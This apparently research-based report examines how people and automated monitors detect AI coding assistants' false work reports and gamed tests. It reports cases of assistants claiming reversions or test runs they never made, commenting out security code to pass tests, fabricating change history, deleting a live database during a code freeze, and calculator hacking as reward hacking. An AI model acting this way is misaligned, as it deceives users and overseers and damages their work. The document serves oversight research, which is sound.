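These rates imply that the assistant's own tests passed in about 77 percent of the stages that were correct according to the hidden tests and in about 70 percent of the stages that were incorrect. A user who saw only that the assistant's tests had passed would have learned very little about whether the work was right.

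A single failed hidden test was enough to fail a stage, so many of the failed stages probably contained mostly working code. The hidden tests seem to have been fair, though. The first author examined 60 stages in which the assistant's own tests had passed and the hidden ones had failed. In 46 of them, the first requirement the assistant missed was either in the written specification or followed from it. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code.

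Wang and colleagues looked at 239 failed stages in which the assistant had tested every stated requirement, its tests had passed, and no earlier failure could explain the result. In 54.4 percent of them, the main problem was wrong logic or a misread specification, and in another 24.3 percent it was a missed case or an unfinished part. An assistant that misreads a requirement can write the same mistake into the code and the test. For example, if it takes the specification to mean that 29 February 2023 should become 1 March, it will write a test that expects 1 March, and the test will pass. To a user who doesn't read the test, this looks the same as deliberate gaming, which the study didn't measure.

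Users can also miss a problem when a test fails. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing run, the assistant dismissed the failure as old or unrelated. It had run the same test on the original code to check this in only 23 of those 321. Transluce saw similar unchecked explanations in real sessions.

Mistakes that nobody notices also affect later work. Among stages that followed a failed stage and ended with the assistant's tests passing, only 24.5 percent passed the hidden tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found a similar effect in chains of 20 requests. On average, ten assistants completed 95 percent of requests given separately, but 51 percent when each request built on the last. By the time something visibly breaks, the original mistake may be several requests back, which makes it harder for the user to connect the failure with the report that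 hid the mistake.

### How well reviewers find faults

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether people could judge code written by language models. Both used models that are now old, and neither involved an assistant working in a real project.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten computer science and electronic engineering students to decide whether programs were correct. The students had experience with Python. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. A small model wrote some of the programs before a round of extra training and the others after it.

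The extra training was meant to reward what human reviewers would approve of, but the researchers didn't have enough human judgements of code to train on directly. They had noticed that students usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

After this training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the students approved them more often. The students' error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6 percent of the incorrect programs before the training and 47.9 percent after it. They spent slightly more time on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so carelessness alone doesn't explain the errors.

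Before the training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some incorrect programs passed all three to five of the student's tests, even though the model had never seen them. The code was also harder to read, so the students relied more on testing. This closely resembles test gaming, because the model had learned to satisfy the kind of test that people tend to write. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study involved only ten students and one small model.

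Reviewers with more time and experience also missed many faults. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and asked other contractors to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

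McAleese and colleagues gave three main reasons for this: the contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help, they sometimes didn't know the software library involved, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The bugs were also harder than usual because the contractors who inserted them could test them on a model and were asked to choose ones that it missed at least once in three attempts. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how many ordinary mistakes a reviewer would miss.

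More recently, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people supervise a coding assistant that edits files by itself (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). Each of the 36 participants used one to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the assistant's code had a planted defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

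Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Someone that confident has no reason to object, let alone report a fault to the developer.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the work than run the supplied checks, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the problem. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the planted defect made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't show this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

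Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. The share they fixed ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. Participants also improved from 27.8 percent in the first half of the study to 51.4 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of this improvement, and in ordinary work nobody tells users which faults they missed.

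Reading the tests isn't a very reliable way to catch a deleted or altered assertion. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to assess assertions written by a language model. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language didn't help overall.

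None of these experiments included an assistant that invented a test run or skipped a required review. They measured how well people find faults in code or tests, which is a different task from finding an invented action. Recognising that a test run is missing doesn't take much skill for someone who opens the transcript, but it can be impossible for someone who reads only the code.

### How closely people look

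Participants in an experiment know that someone is watching, whereas people doing everyday work have other things to do, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Some described skimming summaries and approving commands without examining them, and one watched YouTube while Codex worked. Another checked the system's work at first but stopped after it had done well for a while.

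Several of the people interviewed checked important work more carefully and let small tasks through, which can be a sensible way to divide one's attention. But an assistant can weaken a check during a task the user considers minor, and in Transluce's sessions the small size of a change was often the assistant's reason for doing so.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by AI assistants with those by people in the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review. Those that were reviewed were mostly reviewed by other AI systems, and people often took part by instructing an assistant instead of writing their own assessment. Pull requests by people were more likely to get direct feedback from a person.

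A project's public record often contains no sign that a person checked the assistant's work. This doesn't prove that nobody did, because a developer who asks an assistant for a change may read it carefully and then merge it without leaving a comment.

In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. They still reported using much the same range of checks for both. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), practitioners reviewed human-written code with planted faults, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The label led them to spend more time on the code but not to examine it differently.

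These results are compatible with those of Duma and colleagues. People who review AI-written code may be as thorough as usual, or slightly more so, while much of that code never gets a formal human review. The survey and the eye-tracking study cover only what happens once a review begins, and the survey relies on self-reports.

People may also be less able to judge code they didn't write. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who built a web program with a coding assistant and people who used a chatbot but had to write the code themselves. Those with the assistant did better on the initial task but understood their code less well, and they did no better when they later had to extend it without help. A user who doesn't know how the code works will find it harder to think of an input that might break it.

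SWE-chat also contains hints of lighter checking. In sessions where the assistant wrote virtually all of the committed code, users kept 65.0 percent of what it produced, compared with 55.9 percent in sessions where users and the assistant both wrote the code. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. An automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line in the committed code from the sessions where the assistant wrote nearly everything as in code that people wrote themselves. Different kinds of projects could explain some of that gap, but the users had evidently accepted a good deal of code with problems a scanner could find.

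### Experts, beginners and people who can't read code

The evidence partly supports the objection that skilled developers with good tests catch much of this. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the seven participants who described themselves as advanced Python programmers fixed 57.1 percent of the hidden defects, compared with 39.1 percent for the 23 intermediate programmers and 16.7 percent for the six beginners. Each person had two such tasks, so the advanced group fixed about 8 of 14 defects and the beginners 2 of 12, which is too few for the exact percentages to be reliable. Programming skill seemed to help, but experience with AI tools made no clear difference.

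Real users may also do better than people in an experiment, because they know what their software is for. SWE-chat's "expert nitpickers" are the most common type of user even in sessions where the assistant writes nearly all the code. A developer who has maintained a calendar program for years will probably test a leap day unprompted. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the models in their study, even though their typical contractors didn't.

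Good tests help most when the assistant can't edit them and doesn't know exactly what they contain. In Wang and colleagues' study, hidden tests exposed hundreds of faults that the assistants' own tests had missed. A team that kept a similar set of private tests could expect to catch many of the same mistakes.

But even an expert's tests can miss some of these behaviours. In the Microsoft study, the assistant often passed sound tests without building the library they were meant to check. Tests of the program's behaviour also won't reveal that an assistant merged its code without the required review. An expert can find that in the project's log, but only if they think to look there. So the objection is stronger for ordinary bugs and false claims that a feature works than for weakened checks and invented test runs that do no harm.

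There seems to be no comparable evidence for people who can't read code at all. All participants in the experiments above had some programming knowledge, and even the beginners in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues could write simple scripts. Most SWE-chat users can probably read some code, even those who leave the writing to the assistant.

If the trend from advanced programmers to beginners continues, non-programmers may catch almost no hidden defects, but they may still notice faults that show up in use. Someone who can't read code has to judge a program by trying it, and may do this more thoroughly than a programmer who sees passing tests and moves on. They could well notice that `parse_date` returns nothing for most dates, but would have little chance of recognising the copied test dates that cause this. The rough estimate that users dispute fewer than half of unfaithful reports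 may be too high for people who can't program, because it comes entirely from SWE-chat.

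## What happens after a user notices?

A user's pushback may never reach the company that built the assistant. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), privacy and security controls limit how and when the company's engineers can look at conversations with Claude, particularly those that users haven't reported as feedback.

### Where a complaint can go

Users can report a problem to the developer most directly through a feedback button or command. Anthropic asks people to use the thumbs-down button in its Claude apps, or a command such as `/bug` or `/feedback` in Claude Code. *Wink* (2026) describes a code editor with Like and Dislike buttons, whose developers reviewed the recorded steps of sessions that users had disliked. A developer with such a record can compare the assistant's claims with the commands it ran. But if the user only clicks "Dislike", the developer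 can't tell from the click whether they objected to a false claim or to a slow answer. Developers can also use ratings to train models, as a later section explains.

Many coding assistants also have a public issue tracker, usually on GitHub, where anyone can file a numbered report (an "issue") and read other people's. The user writes the description and decides what to attach. Claude Code keeps its transcripts on the user's computer, so they are easy to attach, but they may contain private code. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) notes that public reports often leave out the exact prompts for reasons such as privacy.

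Other users post screenshots on social media, and a few of those posts end up in the news. Employees can also complain, and the next section covers OpenAI's reports from its own staff.

| Channel | What reaches the developer | Does a transcript come with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button or command | A rating or short complaint | Often, depending on the product |
| Public issue tracker | The user's description, plus comments from others | Only if the user attaches one |
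| Social media | A comment with a screenshot or a link to a shared chat | Usually only part of one |
| Press | A journalist's account of an unusual or harmful case | Rarely |

### False reports on public trackers

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bugs that users had reported on the trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They started from closed issues with a "bug" label, then removed duplicates, reports about obsolete versions and cases where the user had made the mistake. They gave each remaining bug one main symptom. Four of the symptoms bear on the behaviours in this report:

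| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant claimed an action it hadn't performed, or made up results | 45 | 1.2% |
| A status message didn't match what had happened | 151 | 3.9% |
| The assistant's advice or code was wrong in a way that misled the user | 164 | 4.2% |
| The assistant changed more than the user had asked for | 38 | 1.0% |

The first row is closest to fabricated actions. The second probably includes some unfaithful claims by the model, but also faulty messages from the software around it. If every bug in both rows involved a false work report, the share would be about 5 percent, so the true share of false reports is probably between 1.2 and 5 percent.

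The study has no category for gamed tests. Complaints about the special-cased `parse_date` might belong in the third row and complaints about the deleted assertion in the fourth, but the published counts don't separate them from other complaints.

Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58 percent of the disputes that Tang and colleagues found inside sessions, far more than the 1.2 percent among bug reports on the tracker. Much of this difference arises because people also use a tracker to report other problems, such as failed logins and broken keyboard shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues classified 271 of the bugs as being about the model's own behaviour. The 45 false claims of action make up about 17 percent of that group, which is much closer to the share in the session data.

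The researchers removed duplicates, so ten people who complained about the same false claim could count as one bug. They also generally didn't count a single wrong answer from the model as a bug, since it might just reflect the model's instability. A user whose assistant invented one test run would have trouble showing that the defect was repeatable.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that their data contain a reporting bias. They argue that developers tend to report failures that stop their work, but tolerate or correct poor output that lets them keep working.

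Hasan and Biswas searched for safety failures, which they define as unintended harm during ordinary use. Three language models screened 16,586 issues from 13 projects, including Claude Code, and flagged 789 for human review. The reviewers confirmed 547, or 3.3 percent of the issues screened, and rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity. Deception was one of the four dominant risks, along with broken constraints, destructive operations and bypassed authorisation. According to Yang and colleagues, the categories include unsupported claims of action, fabricated evidence and false assurances.

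The high share of severe cases doesn't mean that most misbehaviour is severe. People are more likely to report the loss of a day's work than an exaggerated summary, and the reviewers discarded ordinary bugs that had done no operational harm.

Some of these users recognised test gaming or concealment. One reported that an assistant had got past failing tests by commenting out security code, which Hasan and Biswas rated as medium severity. Another reported that an assistant had fabricated a project's change history to hide its errors, which they rated as high severity. These examples show that such complaints reach public trackers, but not how many users noticed the same behaviour without reporting it.

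A report can also arrive very late. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development project, and it chose an expensive database and duplicated other services without warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

### Two complaints with evidence

In September 2025 a user of Claude Code filed issue #8549 about work on a live web service. The user had told the assistant to add new code without modifying existing code, but it changed a configuration file and the system wouldn't start. When the user objected, the assistant claimed to have reverted the change and reported that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. The assistant had also added a software library without checking that it would run on the service, which caused a crash and an emergency rollback.

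The complaint lists what the assistant did and what it claimed to have done, which is enough to show that it fabricated a reversion rather than made a configuration error. The user also reported losing several hours and no longer trusting the tool.

The second case has a full transcript. A user asked Gemini CLI to move the files in a folder into a new project folder, and it replied that it had already moved them. It then listed the contents of the original folder and found nine items still there. After more attempts, it said that it had lost the files and suggested looking in the computer's Recycle Bin.

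In *ABTest*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) consider the announcement of lost files unsupported too. An assistant's confession is another claim about its actions, so someone investigating the complaint has to check it against the record, just like the original report. Without the transcript, a developer would have had only the user's account and an apology that might be wrong.

Dai and colleagues used 400 issues of this kind to build new tests. They looked for issues that the developer had confirmed and fixed, that had a bug label, or that came with strong evidence. They kept only those detailed enough to reconstruct, for example because the user had attached a transcript or described the state of the files. They then extracted common sequences of work and the operations that had gone wrong, and combined these into 647 test cases in a real project.

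They ran each case once on five combinations of assistant and model. Automated checks flagged 1,573 possible faults, and manual review confirmed 642 of them, or roughly one for every five runs. The faults were of many kinds, so this isn't a rate of false reports. But it shows how much a developer can get from a complaint with enough detail to reproduce the failure.

### What closing an issue means

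There seems to be no published count of how Anthropic closes issues about invented results. The nearest evidence comes from a study of a different kind of complaint, *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026). About 87 percent of the accessibility reports on Claude Code's tracker were closed, and automated accounts had done most of the closing:

| Accessibility reports | Claude Code | Codex |
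|---|---|---|
| Closed | about 87% | 33.8% |
| Closed by an automated account | 73.8% | 0% |
| Status "completed", as a share of closed reports | 11.3% | 66.7% |
| Reports with a comment from someone linked to the maintainers | 4.2% | 2.8% |

The median automated closure on Claude Code's tracker came after 29.4 days. If complaints about invented results follow the same pattern, most are closed after about a month without a visible reply.

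Anthropic staff may still have read these reports. Codex's maintainers commented even less often, yet two thirds of the closed reports on its tracker had the status "completed". A company can fix a problem without replying on the public tracker. But a closed issue on Claude Code's tracker is weak evidence of a fix, and studies that include only closed issues, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, may contain complaints that no developer confirmed.

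### Complaints that came before the company's tests

Anthropic has twice reported that users noticed a decline in quality before its own evaluations detected it. Both cases show what a developer can and can't learn from complaints, though neither was about fabricated actions or gamed tests.

In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Claude. At first Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports had become so frequent and persistent that the company investigated and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

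The first fault, introduced on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased the share. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

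The other two faults began on 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other interfered with how the model chose its next word, and the same request could work once and fail the next time.

These faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints contradicted each other. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company knew that complaints had increased online but had no clear way to link them to particular changes. When complaints spiked on 29 August, its engineers didn't immediately connect them to the traffic change, which looked like routine maintenance.

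The complaints became more useful once Anthropic knew what to look for. It found the word-choice fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic's public status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Opus 3 as affected the same day.

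Something similar happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Effect | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Claude Code seemed less intelligent to users | 4 March to 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 26 March to 10 April |
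| An instruction to write shorter messages | Lower coding quality | 16 to 20 April |

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug that deleted reasoning had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

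The shorter-messages instruction had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation only when it ran a broader set during the investigation. But its tests had already shown that the change to reasoning time slightly lowered intelligence. The company thought the gain in speed was worth it, and users told the company they disagreed.

The number of faults would have been hard to work out from the complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes symptoms that varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. A complaint that "Claude Code got worse" could refer to any of the three changes. Anthropic believes the reasoning bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner, which people had reported as a separate problem.

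The users were nevertheless right that something had changed. Willison (2026), an independent developer commenting on the episode, concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic gives credit for finding and fixing the faults to people who used the `/feedback` command or posted specific, reproducible examples.

These two episodes probably make user reports look more effective than they would be for fabricated actions. Users could compare Claude with how it had worked a week earlier, and many had trouble at about the same time. If a model has fabricated a test run in one of every hundred sessions since its release, there is no sudden change to notice and no spike in complaints. The developer would have to find the pattern in scattered reports that look like the normal variation Anthropic struggled to separate from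 real faults.

### From a screenshot to a public incident

A single public complaint can be enough to make a company change its assistant if the damage is obvious. In July 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after running unauthorised commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), reports of the incident first appeared on X, attracted a lot of attention and forced Replit to update its assistant. Nobody had to show a statistical pattern, because a missing database is hard to overlook or dismiss as a matter of taste.

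Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news stories, which tend to cover cases that are novel, emotional or clearly harmful. To find less dramatic cases, Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched X for examples of "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

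Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5. The researchers then merged posts about the same event and removed experiments, which left 698 incidents.

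Almost three quarters of these incidents (516) scored 5. That score requires a screenshot or transcript that makes scheming more plausible than an ordinary error, but it allows partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 incidents scored 7 or more. The highest score, an 8, went to an incident in which a maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected an agent's proposed change, and the agent responded with a blog post shaming the maintainer.

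The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, and Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But the researchers chose these posts to include known examples, so the test doesn't show how many of the 698 incidents are false alarms. Screenshots can also be fake. A link to a shared chat is harder to forge, but it can't show what a coding assistant did in a terminal.

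The count covers all kinds of AI systems and many kinds of behaviour, and does not separate out false work reports or gamed tests. It also depends heavily on the standard of evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists only 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and 25 of those involved both overreach and deception.

### A count without a denominator

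Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and those that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. The researchers therefore argue that general talk about AI can't explain the whole increase.

They are probably right about that, but the number of posts about AI is a poor measure of how much work people give AI agents. If use of agents also grew 4.9 times, incidents would be no more common per session than before. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, around the start of the final month, and a new model can bring both new users and more ambitious tasks. A move from chatbots to agents would also produce better evidence, since a screenshot of a deleted file is more convincing than one of a strange answer.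 And after a few of these posts have gone viral, other users may be quicker to share their own.

The models may also have become worse, but the study can't separate that from the other explanations. Some press coverage ignored this limitation. Common Dreams, for example, reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October", treating a count of incidents posted on X as a rate of misbehaviour.

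The number of genuine reports depends on three things:

reports = sessions × share of sessions with the behaviour × share of those that users report

Suppose an assistant invents a test run in 1 percent of 100,000 sessions, and users report one case in a hundred. The developer receives ten reports. A few months later, the rate has fallen to 0.5 percent, but there are 300,000 sessions. If users still report one case in a hundred, the developer receives fifteen reports. Reports have risen by half because usage has tripled, even though the assistant invents test runs in half as large a share of sessions.

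Complaints can also fall because a new model's fabrications are harder to spot, even if they are as common as before. A developer that looked only at the number of complaints would mistake this for an improvement.

Drug regulators face the same problem. The UK's Yellow Card scheme lets patients report their own reactions to medicines, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite it as useful even though nobody can guarantee that every report is accurate. A cluster of similar reports can justify investigating a drug, but it can't show how many patients had the reaction, because some never connected it with the medicine and others never reported it.

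A developer that runs its own service at least knows the number of sessions, so it can divide genuine reports by sessions to get a minimum rate. In the first month of the example, that minimum would be 0.01 percent. The true rate was a hundred times higher, and the developer could find that out only by examining sessions that nobody had complained about.

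## What do other ways of looking find that user reports miss?

To measure what user reports miss, researchers would need two independent searches of the same sessions, one by the users and one by someone else. The closest published comparison is in a March 2026 OpenAI post about monitoring the company's internal coding agents. OpenAI said an automated reviewer had flagged every case its employees reported, along with others they hadn't.

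### Employee reports and automated review

The reviewer was a language model, most recently GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read the full record of each session, including the assistant's reasoning. People then looked at the more serious alerts. Over five months, the model reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests rather than ordinary work.

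That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, far below the 1.8 percent of sessions in which Transluce found severe overselling. But the two organisations used their own definitions of severity and looked at different people's work, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's assistants behave better.

The comparison shows that employee reports were incomplete. As with pushback, the lack of reports about the extra cases doesn't mean employees overlooked them. The comparison also can't show how many cases both the employees and the reviewer missed.

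Suppose an assistant misbehaves in 100 sessions, obviously in 20 and subtly in the other 80. Employees report 10 of the obvious cases. The reviewer flags all 20 obvious cases and 30 of the subtle ones. It has then found every case the employees reported and 40 more, but the other 50 remain undiscovered.

Ecologists have a standard way to estimate the size of an animal population from two partial counts:

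estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second) ÷ found by both

In the example, this gives 10 × 50 ÷ 10 = 50 cases, half the true number. The formula works only if the animals caught in the first search are no easier than the others to catch in the second. Misbehaviour that an employee notices is probably also easier for a model to notice, so the formula overstates the share of cases the reviewer finds.

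The number of employee reports matters too. If there were only ten, a reviewer that misses, on average, a quarter of even such conspicuous cases would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching them all.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Automated review can also happen before a model has any users. The method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested at OpenAI has five steps:

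1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed set of instructions for a model judge. The result is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

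The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Codex, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts are about chat rather than coding sessions.

The researchers made forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Five of them are close to the subject here:

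| Per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated or invented tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claimed to have done a task without doing it | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claimed to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Presented information as true when its reasoning indicated otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
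| Used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result here. False accounts of tool results more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within about 4 percent of the observed rate. This increase would have been hard to detect from user reports. Someone who received 1,000 responses would have seen, on average, fewer than one such case with GPT-5.2 and about two with GPT-5.4, and would have had to recognise them as false.

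The fourth row shows a failure. The forecast was for such claims to fall by half, and they rose instead.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast across the GPT-5 models was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might have been 15. A developer could instead simply assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

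Replay did better in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the simple assumption in 8 of them. Developers most want to know about these large changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change this much, so a developer who sees a large predicted change still has to decide whether to believe it.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where the rates should have matched those they observed after release. They estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove much of the error.

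Some limits would remain. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Old conversations may also differ from what people ask of a more capable model. The method generates only one response, so it can't show whether the user would have objected.

### Calculator hacking

OpenAI's main example of what replay can find is a behaviour it calls calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. For example, if a user asked for 17 percent of 2,340, the model might enter the calculation in the browser tool, get 397.8, and present the step as a search.

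Williams and colleagues classify this as reward hacking. Training may have caused it by giving better scores to answers that seemed to be based on a search. This is close to a fabricated action because the model misrepresented how it got the answer, even if the arithmetic was correct.

Calculator hacking was also common in GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in these models. By GPT-5.2 the rate was down to 11 in 100,000 responses. This drop may explain part of the fall in deception between those two models, described earlier, but the overall rates aren't enough to confirm this.

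Neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary mentions a user complaint about calculator hacking or says that anyone looked for one. Some users may well have complained, but most would have had little reason to, since a correct sum doesn't suggest a problem and an unnecessary search looks like extra care. Even a user who noticed something wrong might have complained that the search was slow or pointless, rather than that the model misrepresented what it did.

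Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found calculator hacking before the release. However, they ran this test after the behaviour was known. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, and it was the only new kind of misalignment they were aware of in the ChatGPT conversations from this period. They describe the result as limited evidence of how sensitive the search is.

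Replay predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.4. Instead, it more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. This was the largest error for any category, and the researchers attribute it mainly to differences between the replay and the real product.

### Replaying coding sessions

Coding sessions are harder to replay because the assistant's next step depends on files, programs and network services that may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent.

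Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools for about 120,000 Codex trajectories from OpenAI employees. When the new assistant issued a command, the simulator returned a plausible output. It could use the original session, a copy of the project from that time, a collection of earlier commands and their outputs, and read-only versions of network services. If the command needed nothing outside the project, the simulator could run it on the copy.

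The researchers then gave another model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. Replays with GPT-5.5 before its release indicated that it was more misaligned in most categories, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for user complaints to learn this. The match for GPT-5.4 is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but it doesn't test whether the forecasts for GPT-5.5 were accurate. In OpenAI's coding tests, the next model, GPT-5.6, went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

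Real use can still reveal problems that tests before release miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, added safeguards and replayed a small set of the cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI itself judged everything they missed to be of low severity. However, replaying a small set of known failures can't show how well the safeguards would handle new ones.

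### Checking a work report against its record

The methods described so far look for many kinds of misbehaviour, but Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to look for one, unfaithful claims about work. It gives GPT-6 Astra a work report and the record of the session up to that point. The model picks out the claims it can check, compares each with the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, giving its evidence and reasons. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claims the researchers had already found in disputes, such as a passing test credited to the wrong version of the code.

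For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both methods on the 2,356 claims they could settle in their sample of work reports. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. The counts in the last three rows follow from the published percentages.

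| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims flagged | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 | 78 |

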